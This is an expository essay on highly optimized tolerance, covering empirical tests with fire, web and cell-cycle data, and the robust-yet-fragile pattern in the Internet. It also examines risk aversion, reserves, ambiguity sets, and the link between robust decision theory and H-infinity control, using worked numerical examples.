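Carlson and Doyle's formulation of HOT minimises average loss under one known probability distribution. This makes it closer to LQG than to H-infinity control, where the controller must work for every plant in the uncertainty set, however improbable.

For the two hazards, a worst-case designer would choose the equal split to minimize the larger loss. That choice doesn't depend on the probabilities, so errors in them can't make the loss exceed 2. This removes the fragility that comes from neglecting unlikely hazards on the list, but the average loss is higher when the original probabilities are right.

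If the third hazard is not on the list, a worst-case designer also gives it nothing, and its loss is just as unbounded. But this result depends on the allocation model's assumption that resources spent on one hazard do nothing for another. Feedback loops do not generally work this way, since a controller designed for one set of plants may also stabilise many plants outside the set.

HOT therefore does not by itself show that H-infinity control is fragile. One would also have to show that meeting the worst-case requirement makes the system less robust to perturbations outside the uncertainty set. The unstable plant with a sensor delay is one such case, because raising the gain increased its tolerance of flat perturbations but reduced its tolerance of delay. Bode's integral establishes a similar trade-off between frequencies for linear loops that meet its conditions. Neither result depends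 on hazards being rare or follows from the forest model.

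## Does highly optimized tolerance describe real systems?

The theory of HOT includes two claims about real systems. The first is that optimization against expected hazards explains why failure sizes so often follow power laws. The second is that optimized systems are hypersensitive to perturbations nobody planned for. These claims need different evidence, because data on fire sizes can help test the first but can't show what would happen if someone breached a firebreak.

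Most of the data concern power laws. The fits are good, but they don't show that optimization caused the pattern. The claim about hypersensitivity has been tested with fewer measurements, but it is somewhat better supported for engineered systems, because engineers know how these systems work and can trace how they fail.

### Web pages, fires and a compressed file

In *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, Doyle and Carlson compared their allocation model with three data sets. For large events, the model predicts that the share of events of size l or more is proportional to l^(−1/β), where β describes how quickly losses fall as more resources are allocated.

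The web data covered 130,000 file transfers to 591 users at Boston University in 1994 and 1995. Doyle and Carlson treated a website as one long document that its designer cuts into linked files. Short files download faster, but links take up space and attention. Doubling the number of links halves the file length, so β and the predicted exponent are both 1. The fire data covered 4,284 fires on US Fish and Wildlife Service land between 1986 and 1995. Firebreaks divide a two-dimensional forest, so β is 2 and the predicted exponent is 1/2. For the third data set, Doyle and Carlson compressed the text of one of their own papers. For compression, β is 0 and the model predicts no power law.

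These arguments fixed β, and therefore the shape of each curve, before any fitting. Doyle and Carlson adjusted only the constants that set the scale, and the curves matched the data closely. Three other sets of fire data also matched β = 2, while a trial with β = 3/2 was clearly worse. The self-organized criticality model of forests has an exponent of about 0.15, which implies far too many large fires.

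The compressed file isn't much of a test, because the compression algorithm minimises the average length of the code words, which is the optimization that the model assumes. Doyle and Carlson acknowledge that nobody did anything similar for the websites or the forests. They reply that their data combine many sites, so departures from the optimum should roughly cancel if they are unrelated to one another.

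A bigger difficulty is that fires from periods without human intervention show about the same exponents as recent ones. Doyle and Carlson suggest that natural barriers stop a fire front in the same way as firebreaks, but they call their conclusions about forests "much more speculative" than their other conclusions. *Dynamic Resource Allocation in Disaster Response* describes a process that could replace the designer by favouring, over time, vegetation suited to the local pattern of fires. We can't tell from fire sizes alone whether such a process exists.

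Doyle and Carlson also worked backwards, using the model to infer the probabilities from the observed sizes. They did not measure how likely each hazard was or how much protection it received, so they did not test the theory's central idea that more probable hazards receive more protection.

Doyle and Carlson's strongest evidence is how the power law changes with a system's dimension. Lowering the dimension makes the power law steeper in HOT models but shallower in models based on criticality. Brush fires in the rugged terrain of California fit β = 1, which is steeper than the forest data. Web data from the later 1990s were also steeper than those from 1995. This would make sense if denser linking had lowered β in the 1995 data, since β falls to 1/2 when every file in a region links to every other. Both trends favour HOT over criticality. But they had no independent measurement of the terrain's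 effective dimension, so they could choose the value that fitted.

*Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance* (2005) extended the comparison to historical fire catalogues and a detailed simulation of how fires spread, and both agreed with the HOT model. The catalogues strengthen the case that the predicted shape is right, but the simulation's agreement with the HOT model adds little evidence that anything optimized the landscape.

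### Why the exponents disagree

The forest model that introduced HOT does not produce the exponent of real fires. Newman and colleagues solved a smooth version of it exactly, and the main steps are short. Let p be the density of sparks at some place and s the size of the stand there. The expected loss to fire, per unit of land, is ps. The cost of firebreaks, also per unit of land, is proportional to 1/√s, because small stands have more edge for their area. The total is smallest when

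s ∝ p^(−2/3), or equivalently p ∝ s^(−3/2).

If the sparks follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the chance that a spark lands where the spark density is below p is proportional to p. Those places have stands larger than s, so the chance of a fire of size s or more is proportional to s^(−3/2).

Newman and colleagues confirmed this exponent by simulating a forest on a 128 by 128 grid. They could not explain for certain why Carlson and Doyle's simulation had given about 1, but suggested that it may have produced too few data points. The differences are large in practice:

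| Source | Exponent | Share of fires above a given size that are at least ten times that size |
|---|---|---|
| Self-organized criticality model | 0.15 | 71% |
| Real forest fires | about 0.5 | 32% |
| Allocation model | 0.5 | 32% |
| Carlson and Doyle's simulated forest | about 1 | 10% |
| Exact solution by Newman and colleagues | 1.5 | 3% |

The allocation model gives a different exponent, although both models relate probability to loss in the same way, with p ∝ l^(−3/2) in two dimensions. The models differ in how many hazards of each size they contain. The bell curve determines these numbers in the exact solution, while Doyle and Carlson in effect assume that the hazards are evenly spaced in size, which lowers the exponent from 3/2 to 1/2.

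Manning and colleagues concede that this step is valid only if the data contain enough closely spaced sizes. They suggest that real records do, because the records combine many systems or long periods. They also say they have no clear example of data that fit the smooth model, perhaps because people seldom record small fires, outages and downloads. Their preference for the allocation model therefore rests partly on how well it fits the data, so the same data are weaker evidence for it.

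They don't defend the original grid as a realistic forest either, because on a very large grid a designer could eliminate nearly all fire damage at almost no cost, whereas real firebreaks cost money to cut and maintain.

### Getting out what went in

In *Re-inventing Willis*, Simkin and Roychowdhury object that HOT derives its power law from other power laws. Carlson and Doyle assume that the loss from a failure grows as a power of its size, and that the resources needed to contain it fall as a power of its size. Simkin and Roychowdhury initially count a third assumption, about how many sites have each probability of failure, but then show that a wide range of distributions would work, so the first two assumptions are enough.

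They also question why the risk of failure should fall steadily with distance, as it does in Carlson and Doyle's examples. This makes sense to them only if "distance" means a ranking of sites from most to least likely to fail.

Their formula makes it possible to see what the exponent depends on. Let N(p) be the number of sites with a failure probability near p. For a two-dimensional forest, the formula gives:

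| N(p) for small p | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Constant | 3 |
| Proportional to p^(−1), as with the bell curve | 3/2 |
| Proportional to p^(−5/3) | 1/2 |

Under the bell curve, as many sites have a failure probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. To match the exponent of real fires, the group with the lower failure probabilities must contain about 4.6 times as many sites as the other.

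The objection is only partly fair. Firebreaks follow a power law because the edge of a stand grows more slowly than its area, and optimization explains why less likely hazards cause larger losses. But the exponent that matched the fire data depends on N(p), which optimization does not determine. Researchers could check this part of the theory by mapping how likely fires are to start in different parts of a landscape, without using fire sizes. The theory also needs a designer who cares only about the average loss; Newman and colleagues found that risk aversion cuts off the tail of the power law.

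Even recognising a power law is difficult. Marković and Gros (2013), in *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature*, show that other distributions, such as the log-normal, can look like a power law over a limited range of sizes. They report that Clauset and colleagues used stricter statistical methods to re-examine data that earlier researchers had fitted with power laws, and found that some of the data followed exponential or log-normal distributions. In other cases a power law remained possible, but the tests could not single out one distribution as the best.

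The data Marković and Gros plot include wildfires on US federal land and Internet file sizes, neither of which follows a power law over its whole range. This does not refute the allocation model, whose predicted curve flattens for small events, but it means that only part of the data provides evidence for the exponent. Even a perfect power law would not establish that optimization was the cause.

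### Fragile steps in cell division

Evidence for hypersensitivity has to come from perturbing a system or a model of one. Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) attempted this in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance*. They reasoned that if evolution has made the control of cell division a HOT system, the steps it is most sensitive to should often be the ones that go wrong in cancer, and drugs that act on those steps should be unusually effective.

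They used three published mathematical models. One covers the whole cycle of cell growth and division. The other two each cover a checkpoint, where a cell stops unless conditions are right to continue. The first checkpoint comes before the cell copies its DNA, and the second stops a cell with damaged DNA from dividing.

For each model, Nayak and colleagues generated up to 500 versions by randomly changing every parameter by up to a factor of ten. They calculated how strongly a small further change in each parameter would affect protein concentrations. They then ranked the parameters by average sensitivity and counted as fragile the top-ranked ones that together accounted for 95 percent of the total.

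| Model | Parameters | Counted as fragile | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint before DNA copying | 44 | 29 | about 65% |
| Checkpoint for DNA damage | 40 | 13 | about 32% |
| Whole cycle | 74 | 57 | about 77% |

Three numerical methods gave nearly the same rankings, and varying the size of the random changes made little difference in the one model where the team tried it. But if every parameter mattered equally, 95 percent of them would be on the list. Only the DNA-damage model clearly depends on a few steps.

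Nayak and colleagues then searched the medical literature and found drugs that act on many of the fragile steps. Several inhibitors of CDC25, an enzyme involved in the most sensitive step of the first checkpoint model, had shown promise in the laboratory. Flavopiridol, which blocks a family of enzymes that drive cell division, was in 52 active clinical trials.

They also report contrary evidence. The model of the first checkpoint is very sensitive to the complex of the protein cyclin E and the enzyme CDK2, yet mice without CDK2 are born healthy. Mice can also lose either of their two cyclin E genes without obvious harm. Other proteins may compensate, which would make the real cell more robust than the model.

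Nayak and colleagues conclude that their results support HOT, although they call their comparison with the literature "anecdotal". The support is weak. HOT predicts robustness to common perturbations and fragility to rare ones, but the study varied all the parameters in the same way, without distinguishing changes that cells often encounter from those they rarely do. It also didn't compare the network with a less optimized one, and almost any network could be more sensitive to some parameters than to others. It isn't surprising that drugs exist for some of the listed steps, since the list for one checkpoint includes 29 of 44 parameters, and especially since drug developers already knew that many of these proteins drive cell division.

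### The Internet's weak points

Engineers designed the Internet, so they can check claims about its weak points against that design. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) studied a map of the Internet in which most nodes had few links and a few hubs had very many. Removing 2.5 percent of the nodes at random left the average number of steps between two nodes unchanged, while removing the best-connected 2.5 percent more than tripled it. They concluded that such networks tolerate accidents but are very vulnerable to attacks on their hubs.

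Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, agreed that the Internet is robust yet fragile but disputed where it is fragile. A router can handle only so much traffic, so it can have many slow connections or a few fast ones. The routers at the core have a few fast connections, while those with the most connections are at the edge, where they serve many ordinary users. Destroying one of these edge routers would cut off its users but hardly affect anyone else.

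In their account, the serious weaknesses are in the protocols, the shared rules by which routers exchange information about available paths. Routers trust the information they receive, which lets traffic flow around a broken machine but also lets a faulty or hijacked router spread false information. This can do much more harm than a router that stops working. HOT requires this causal pattern, in which the mechanism that protects against the expected failure also spreads the unexpected one.

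The two groups were partly describing different things, since the nodes on the 2000 map were whole networks run by separate organisations and the 2005 argument is mainly about individual routers. But a map of links doesn't show how much traffic each link carries, and Doyle, Alderson and colleagues showed that networks with the same number of links at each node can differ enormously in capacity. The number of links per node therefore doesn't identify a network's design, just as the exponent of a distribution of fire sizes doesn't identify what produced it.

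The engineering account is more convincing about where the weak points are because it includes what the routers do and how much capacity they have. But it describes a single system and doesn't show that a less optimized Internet would be less fragile.

### Responsive networks are easier to destabilise

Pasqualetti and colleagues proved a more general result about networks whose nodes influence one another linearly. They define responsiveness as the average energy of the network's reaction to inputs, and fragility as 1/r, where r is the size of the smallest change in the connections that would make the network unstable.

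A network with one node shows why the two go together. Let its state x obey

dx/dt = −rx + u

where u is the input. A brief unit push moves x to 1, after which it decays as e^(−rt). The total energy of this response, the integral of x² over time, is 1/(2r). If r is 1, the response is 0.5, and a change of size 1 in the node's effect on itself is enough to stop it from returning to rest. If r is 0.1, the response is ten times as large, but a change of only 0.1 has the same effect. The weak pull back to rest causes both the strong response and the fragility.

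For a network of n nodes whose connections are equally strong in both directions, the general result is

responsiveness ≤ (m/n) × 1/(2r)

where m is the number of nodes that receive inputs. If the network doubles in size while m stays the same, keeping the same responsiveness requires the upper limit on r to fall by half. Strongly one-way connections loosen the limit, so such networks can respond more for a given r. The inequality also works in only one direction. A very responsive network must be fragile, but an unresponsive one may be fragile too.

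Pasqualetti and colleagues checked the trade-off between responsiveness and robustness in simplified models from three fields. In a model of queues of vehicles, responsiveness and fragility both rose with the speed of the lead vehicle. In a model of neurons, an algorithm made an initially unstable network more robust but less responsive. In an ecological model, the network became more responsive and more fragile as another algorithm adjusted the interactions between species to increase their total abundance.

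The ecological model comes closest to HOT's second claim, because the algorithm improved one measure of performance and increased fragility as a side effect. The theorem doesn't involve optimization or a list of expected hazards, and its measure of responsiveness includes strong reactions to unwanted noise. It therefore belongs with Bode's integral as a limit on what linear systems can do. For a real ecosystem or road, it applies only near an equilibrium, where a linear model is a good approximation.

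## Safety margins and risk aversion: what backing off buys

In the forest model of HOT, rare disasters result from minimizing only the average loss. A more cautious designer could give large losses extra weight. Newman and colleagues analyzed this case and called the result "constrained optimization with limited deviations", or COLD.

They argue that maximising the average is risky even when the designer has made no mistakes, and compare it to a well-known gambling problem. Suppose a coin pays three times the stake for heads and nothing for tails. A gambler who stakes everything on each of ten tosses multiplies his average wealth by 58, but he goes broke unless all ten land heads, a one in 1,024 chance. Smaller stakes would give a lower average but a much better chance of keeping some money.

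### Making large fires count for more

In COLD, the forester maximises the average of a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome:

u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α

Here s is the share of the forest that burns, and α sets the degree of risk aversion. When α is 1, utility is the share that survives, so the forester again maximises yield. When α is below 1, each additional loss matters more if the fire is already large, and it counts (1 − s)^(α−1) times as much as the first tree lost. With α = −3, losing another 1 percent of the forest counts 16 times as much once half has burned, and 10,000 times as much once 90 percent has burned. For any α below 0, utility falls without limit as s approaches 1, so the forester will not accept any appreciable chance of losing everything.

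Newman and colleagues held the total area of firebreaks fixed and found that, in two dimensions, the best stand sizes satisfy

p × s^(3/2) × (1 − s)^(α−1) = λ

where p is the density of sparks at a given place and λ is a constant. For small stands 1 − s is close to 1, so risk aversion hardly changes how their size depends on the sparks. For large stands the difference is considerable. A risk-neutral forester would let a stand cover half the forest if sparks there were about 350 times rarer than in places where stands cover 1 percent. With α = −3, they would have to be about 5,400 times rarer.

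Small fires therefore still follow the power law, but large ones become much less frequent than it predicts. With α = −5, the power law holds over only about a fifth of the range of fire sizes. This protection makes the common fires larger, even when the firebreaks take up no more land, because the forester has to move some of them from exposed areas to quieter ones.

On a 128 by 128 grid with a Gaussian distribution of sparks, risk aversion lowered the mean yield only slightly, from 0.904 for the risk-neutral design to 0.900 for α = −3 and 0.888 for α = −5. But the share of land left bare or burned rose by about a sixth, from 9.6 percent for the risk-neutral design to 11.2 percent for α = −5.

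Newman and colleagues warn that caution could require a larger sacrifice in other models, including a forest with expensive firebreaks and the allocation model. The sacrifice looks small in the grid model because firebreaks there cost so little, a feature Manning and colleagues count among the model's "pathologies".

### Does COLD also protect against mistakes?

These results assume that the firebreaks have no gaps and that the forester knows where sparks tend to land. HOT's fragility appears when one of these assumptions fails. Newman and colleagues conjecture that COLD helps then too, because its largest stands are smaller. If a gap in a firebreak joins two stands, the combined stand is smaller than it would be under HOT, and if sparks start landing in unexpected places, there is less to burn. They did not test this, and the later studies described below bear on it only indirectly.

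A calculation for the 600 km strip of forest supports half of the conjecture. With the same three firebreaks and expected sparks, maximising average utility with α = −3 gives sections of about 1.2, 2.7, 15.6 and 580 km, instead of 1, 1.9, 6.4 and 591 km.

| Layout of the strip | Average loss, expected sparks | Same sparks, last firebreak breached | Average loss, uniform sparks |
|---|---|---|---|
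| Risk-neutral | 1.6 km | 35 km | 582 km |
| Risk-averse, α = −3 | 1.9 km | 13 km | 562 km |
| Evenly spaced | 150 km | 150 km | 150 km |

Risk aversion cuts the damage from a breach by almost two thirds but raises the average loss by 0.3 km. It barely helps against uniform sparks, because the last section still covers 97 percent of the strip. With so few firebreaks, the forester avoids disaster by making it improbable. Moving the last firebreak from 9 km to 20 km from the road cuts the expected share of sparks landing beyond it from one in 10,000 to about one in 300 million. The second figure depends entirely on the far tail of the spark distribution, which a forester could hardly check against records of past fires.

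The strip is an extreme case, and a forester with more firebreaks could afford to divide the quiet land as well. But the formula for stand sizes has the same feature: wherever p approaches zero, the best s approaches 1, whatever the degree of risk aversion. Risk aversion takes the probabilities as known. It gives large losses more weight, but a hazard that the designer wrongly considers almost impossible can still end up with almost no protection. (Doubt about the probabilities themselves calls for ambiguity aversion, a different kind of caution.)

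Cautious operation can also have effects that a one-spark model leaves out. Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2009), in *The impact of risk-averse operation on the likelihood of extreme events*, modelled an infrastructure whose load grows a little every day and whose engineers upgrade components after failures. In their model, risk-averse operation made failures less frequent but extreme events more probable. This does not contradict COLD, which treats risk aversion as a utility function for a fixed layout, whereas their model treats it as a way of operating a changing system.

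### Backing off from the peak

Carlson and Doyle had already suggested a simpler remedy. A designer can make the forest robust to further perturbations, such as flaws in the layout or several sparks at once, "at some cost in yield". They give the example of backing off from the peak yield by planting the forest somewhat less densely.

In the checkerboard corner of that sparser forest, a spark burns a single tree. If someone plants a tree on a bare site there by mistake, it joins at most four others, so a fire can burn five. A misplaced tree in a firebreak between two stands of 100 joins them, so a fire can burn 201.

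Backing off differs from COLD in that the sparser forest still has a power-law tail of large fires, the rare disasters that COLD targets. Carlson and Doyle did not calculate how much more tolerant of flaws the margin makes their example.

The version of the forest model in which sparks are equally likely everywhere gives a rough estimate of how much yield one kind of margin sacrifices. If the forester makes every firebreak two sites wide instead of one, a single misplaced tree can touch only one stand, so it can't let fire cross. The best yield falls from 0.79 to 0.70 on a 32 by 32 grid, but only from 0.94 to 0.90 on a 256 by 256 grid. Two misplaced trees side by side can still let fire cross, and the wider firebreaks don't protect against a change in where the sparks land.

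### Forests with many owners

A forest can become less fragile to a change in where sparks land without anyone intending it. In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) divided a 128 by 128 grid into equal square plots with separate owners. Each owner maximised the expected number of surviving trees on his own plot, minus the cost of planting, ignoring the effect on his neighbours. The number of owners ranged from one, which is the ordinary HOT forest, to 16,384, one for each site. In the simulation, the owners replanted in turn until the layout was close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no owner can gain by changing only his own plot.

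Lightning was most likely in the top left corner. To measure fragility, Vorobeychik and colleagues moved the centre of the lightning distribution to a random place, kept the trees where they were, and recalculated the owners' total utility. They repeated this 30 to 80 times for each forest. Forests with 16 to 1,024 owners were much less fragile than those with one. With fewer than 256 owners, total utility under the original lightning distribution also stayed fairly close to the optimum in most settings.

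Owners in quiet areas clear firebreaks because they can't rely on their neighbours. A single designer puts nearly all the firebreaks in the top left corner and leaves the rest of the forest connected. An owner further away worries that a fire will spread in from a badly protected plot, so he clears some land along his border, and neighbours sometimes build a shared firebreak. With as few as 16 owners, the firebreaks were spread almost evenly over the grid and had little to do with where lightning usually struck. Many of them waste land from the single designer's point of view, but they become useful when lightning starts striking elsewhere.

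When the forest is divided among 4,096 owners, each plot is only two sites by two, too small for a firebreak to be worthwhile unless the fire risk is very high. If planting is free, almost everyone plants everywhere and total utility drops nearly to zero.

The study also complicates the argument for COLD. As the number of owners grew, large fires under the original lightning became more common, and the 90th percentile of fire size rose consistently. So the forests with several owners had a heavier tail than the HOT forest but were less fragile to a change in the lightning. The tail doesn't determine fragility because it reflects where the designer expects lightning to strike. A huge stand where lightning rarely strikes adds almost nothing to that tail, but it burns when the lightning moves. On the 600 km strip, risk aversion nearly eliminated the largest fires under the expected sparks but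 left the forest almost as exposed to uniform ones as before.

Vorobeychik and colleagues show that moderate inefficiency can make a system more tolerant of a changed environment, if it happens to put protection where the optimal design has none. Their equilibria are approximate, however, and come from one family of lightning distributions. They also did not test COLD, because none of the owners in their model was risk-averse.

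### Keeping something in reserve

None of these remedies deals directly with a hazard that is missing from the model. In the two-hazard example, a hazard that gets a share r of the resources causes a loss of 1/r. Minimising the average squared loss instead of the average loss, a simple form of risk aversion, changes the best split from 75/25 to about 68/32 and raises the expected loss from 1.60 to 1.64. If the two probabilities are actually reversed, the expected loss is 2.92 instead of 3.73, so caution does help with this error. But a third hazard that nobody listed still gets no resources, and its loss is still unbounded.

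Brattle's *High-Impact, Low-Probability* (2019), a consultancy report for the Australian Energy Market Commission, makes the same distinction for electricity supply. It discusses whether customers' risk aversion justifies giving rare, severe shortages more weight than their probability implies. It then discusses, as an unrelated problem, the possibility that planners' models omit or underestimate some of these events.

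Suppose the designer sets aside 10 percent of the resources for unlisted hazards. The two known hazards share the remaining 90 percent in the same proportions as before, so their expected loss rises from 1.60 to 1.60/0.9, or 1.78. If an unlisted hazard appears and the whole reserve is effective against it, its loss is 1/0.1, or 10.

| Share held in reserve | Expected loss from the listed hazards | Loss from an unlisted hazard |
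|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 | Unbounded |
| 1% | 1.62 | 100 |
| 5% | 1.68 | 20 |
| 10% | 1.78 | 10 |
| 25% | 2.13 | 4 |

The first few percent of reserve bring most of the benefit. To choose among these rows by average loss, the designer would need a probability for the unlisted hazard. If that probability is about 2 percent, a reserve of 10 percent is best. Nobody can estimate the probability well, though a designer may still be confident that it isn't zero.

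A general reserve is also better than guessing at particular hazards. If there are ten possible hazards and the designer commits 1 percent of the resources to each, whichever one occurs causes a loss of 100. Keeping the same 10 percent uncommitted limits the loss to 10. The reserve may also work against an eleventh hazard that the designer did not think of, whereas risk aversion rearranges losses among the events already in the model.

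This holds only if the designer can use the reserve against the hazard that arrives. A fire crew, unlike a firebreak, can move to an unexpected fire. If the reserve is half as effective as the calculation assumes, the loss is 20, and if it has no effect, the designer has accepted the extra 0.18 for no benefit. A reserve that can also help with the listed hazards after they strike may not raise the average loss at all. If the 10 percent can join whichever defence needs it, the expected loss from the two listed hazards falls to 1.47, below the original 1.60.

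Reserves are also hard to keep because they look like waste until something unexpected happens. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes how this happens in supply chains. Inventories protect firms from one another's failures, but they cost money, so competition keeps pushing firms to cut them, and the network drifts towards the point where small shocks cause large disruptions. In the model it describes, enough alternative suppliers shift that point and can eliminate the fragile regime.

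## Ambiguity sets: what a worst-case decision maker is promised

A reserve helps against hazards that nobody listed, but a designer may also doubt the probabilities of the listed ones. Decision theorists have extended worst-case design to this doubt by replacing the single probability model that the risk-averse forester trusted with a set of several models, called an ambiguity set.

### Betting on an unknown urn

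Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls that are red or black in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn than the second, whether the bet is on red or on black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains both preferences, because red and black would each need a probability below one half.

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), suggest that a person who knows too little to settle on one probability considers a set of them, and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. For example, a bet might pay $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with balls of two colours. If the person knows that half the balls are of each colour, the bet is worth $50. If the proportion is unknown and the set contains every possible proportion,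 the bet is worth $0 at worst, whichever colour the person picks. Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility because the person chooses the option with the highest minimum. In terms of losses, the person chooses the option whose largest expected loss is smallest.

The 1989 paper's main result is that a person's preferences fit this rule exactly when they satisfy a short list of axioms. Ordinary expected utility requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with any third gamble. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third gamble is equally good in every state of the world. They also assume that someone who is indifferent between two gambles likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black from the second urn gives an even chance of winning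 whatever the urn contains, so mixing removes the ambiguity.

The theorem derives the set from the person's preferences and doesn't show that the real probabilities lie in it. As in robust control, the guarantee is that if the real probabilities are in the set, the expected loss is no greater than the worst expected loss calculated over it.

### Hedging the two-hazard design

In the two-hazard example, where a share r of the resources leaves a loss of 1/r, the best split for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 was 75/25, with an expected loss of 1.60. Suppose the designer now trusts only that the first hazard's probability, p1, lies between 0.7 and 0.95. The second hazard gets less protection, so the expected loss is highest when p1 is 0.7. Minimising

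0.7/r1 + 0.3/r2

gives r = (0.604, 0.396), with a guaranteed expected loss of 1.92. If p1 really is 0.9, the hedged design loses 1.74, so hedging costs 0.14. If p1 is 0.7, hedging saves 0.22.

When p1 is actually 0.1, far outside the set, the hedged design loses 2.44, which is more than the guaranteed figure but much less than the 3.73 the unhedged design loses. If the set includes every value of p1 from 0 to 1, the worst-case choice is again the equal split, which loses 2 whatever p1 is.

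Hedging helps outside the set here because it moves the design towards equal protection, but it can also do harm there. Suppose there are three hazards with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Without hedging, the second and third hazards each get 20.7 percent of the resources, and each would cause a loss of 4.83. Now suppose the designer doesn't know how the first two hazards divide their combined 0.9, but still treats the third hazard's 0.1 as certain. The worst-case design gives the first two 40.5 percent each and the third only 19.1 percent. The largest expected loss over the set falls from 4.83 to 2.75, but the loss if the third hazard strikes rises from 4.83 to 5.24. The effect is small, but it is the robust-yet-fragile pattern in its causal sense, because some of the resources used to protect against the doubt inside the set were taken from protection against a doubt outside it.

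### An opponent who pays for distortions

An ambiguity set needs a boundary, and the designer may have no good reason to put it at 0.7 and not at 0.65. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed an alternative, drawing on robust control, in *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty* (2001), and later work. Their decision maker has one nominal model, p, and imagines an opponent who can replace it with any other model, q. The opponent pays θ times the relative entropy of q from p, which is

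KL(q, p) = Σ q_i ln(q_i/p_i).

Relative entropy is zero when the two models agree, and grows as data generated by q would more easily reveal that p is wrong. The decision maker scores each design by the most that the opponent can gain from it, after paying:

V = max over q of {E_q[loss] − θ KL(q, p)} = θ ln E_p[exp(loss/θ)]

where E_q means the average under model q. Economists call the resulting rankings multiplier preferences. The opponent's best choice multiplies each probability p_i by a factor proportional to exp(loss_i/θ), so the worst outcomes gain the most probability. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), pass on a description of this as a statistical version of Murphy's law.

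For the 75/25 design and θ = 2, the opponent raises the second hazard's probability from 0.10 to about 0.30, and V is 1.83. A split of about 67/33 has the lowest V. When θ is very large, the penalty deters the opponent from distorting the probabilities, and the best design returns to 75/25. As θ approaches zero, the best design approaches the equal split.

The formula on the right uses only the nominal probabilities. As Hansen and Sargent point out, the criterion therefore ranks options exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would if they trusted the nominal model but gave large losses exponentially more weight. An observer can't tell from such choices alone whether a designer doubts the probabilities or dislikes large losses. Minimising the average squared loss, the simple form of risk aversion applied to this example earlier, gave almost the same design, 68/32.

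### The link to H-infinity control

Control engineers call this exponential criterion risk-sensitive. Keith Glover and Doyle showed in 1988 that the standard H-infinity controller for linear plants is also optimal for a risk-sensitive criterion. The reason is easiest to see in the game against the disturbance, where each unit of disturbance energy lowered the opponent's score by γ².

Suppose the nominal model says that random noise of unit strength drives the plant. An opponent who adds a systematic push w to the noise changes the probability model, and the relative entropy of the change is half the energy of w. Charging θ per unit of entropy is then the same as charging θ/2 per unit of energy, so the two games coincide when

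θ = 2γ².

The worst disturbance becomes a worst-case model. For the plant dy/dt = y + u with γ = 2, or θ = 8, deviations in this model grow at a rate of 1.77y instead of y. *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2002) treats the perturbations of robust control as the set of models in maxmin expected utility.

Both games fail when the opponent's price is too low. That plant has no stabilising controller for γ of 1 or less, which corresponds to θ of 2 or less. A forecasting problem from the 2023 paper shows why. A forecaster's loss is the squared error, and the nominal model says that errors follow a bell curve with variance 1. The opponent inflates the variance to θ/(θ − 2), and the forecaster's score is

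V = −(θ/2) ln(1 − 2/θ).

V is 1.12 when θ is 10, 1.39 when θ is 4 and 2.64 when θ is 2.2. At θ = 2 it becomes infinite, because each further increase in variance raises the expected loss by more than it raises the opponent's penalty. Every forecast then has an infinitely bad score, so the criterion can't rank them. This value of θ is the breakdown point, the most doubt that the decision maker can express in a given problem. Above it, the best forecast is the same as without any doubt; the opponent increases the spread of the errors but doesn't change their average. The two-hazard problem has no breakdown point, because its losses are finite and V can't exceed the largest of them.

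### A bound that weakens gradually

The penalty also yields a guarantee for every model, however far from the nominal one. Let q* be the opponent's best choice. Substituting its formula into the definition of relative entropy gives, for any model q,

KL(q, q*) = KL(q, p) − E_q[loss]/θ + V/θ.

Relative entropy is never negative, so

E_q[loss] ≤ V + θ KL(q, p).

For the 75/25 design with θ = 2, the bound compares with the real expected loss as follows:

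| True p1 | Relative entropy from the nominal model | Bound on expected loss | Actual expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.83 | 1.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 1.91 | 1.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 2.85 | 2.67 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 5.34 | 3.73 |

The bound is nearly exact at p1 = 0.7, because that is almost the model the opponent chooses. With the probabilities reversed, the bound is correct but useless, since neither hazard can cause a loss above 4. But the inequality holds for every positive θ, so the designer can fix the design first and then choose θ to calculate the bound. At θ = 0.607, the bound for the reversed probabilities is 3.73, which is exactly the loss.

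A hard set gives no guarantee outside its edge, although the expected loss doesn't jump there. For the design hedged against p1 between 0.7 and 0.95, each drop of 0.1 in p1 below 0.7 adds only about 0.09 to the expected loss. The designer can calculate this because the example has two hazards with known losses. In a problem with thousands of possible outcomes, the entropy bound is valuable because it covers all the models at once. The bound also applies when the hard set consists of all models within some relative entropy of the nominal one, because the worst-case calculation then supplies a suitable θ.

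### Hazards that the nominal model rules out

If q gives any probability to an event that p considers impossible, KL(q, p) is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. A third hazard with a nominal probability of zero therefore gets no resources for any value of θ, and it also got none from the risk-neutral and worst-case designers.

Including the hazard, even with a rough probability, changes this far more than it did for the risk-neutral designer. With a probability of one in 10,000 and θ = 2, the third hazard gets about 8 percent of the resources instead of 0.8 percent, and its loss is about 12 instead of 127. The expected loss is 1.80 instead of 1.63. The result isn't very sensitive to that probability. At one in a million, the hazard still gets about 5 percent of the resources and causes a loss of 19.

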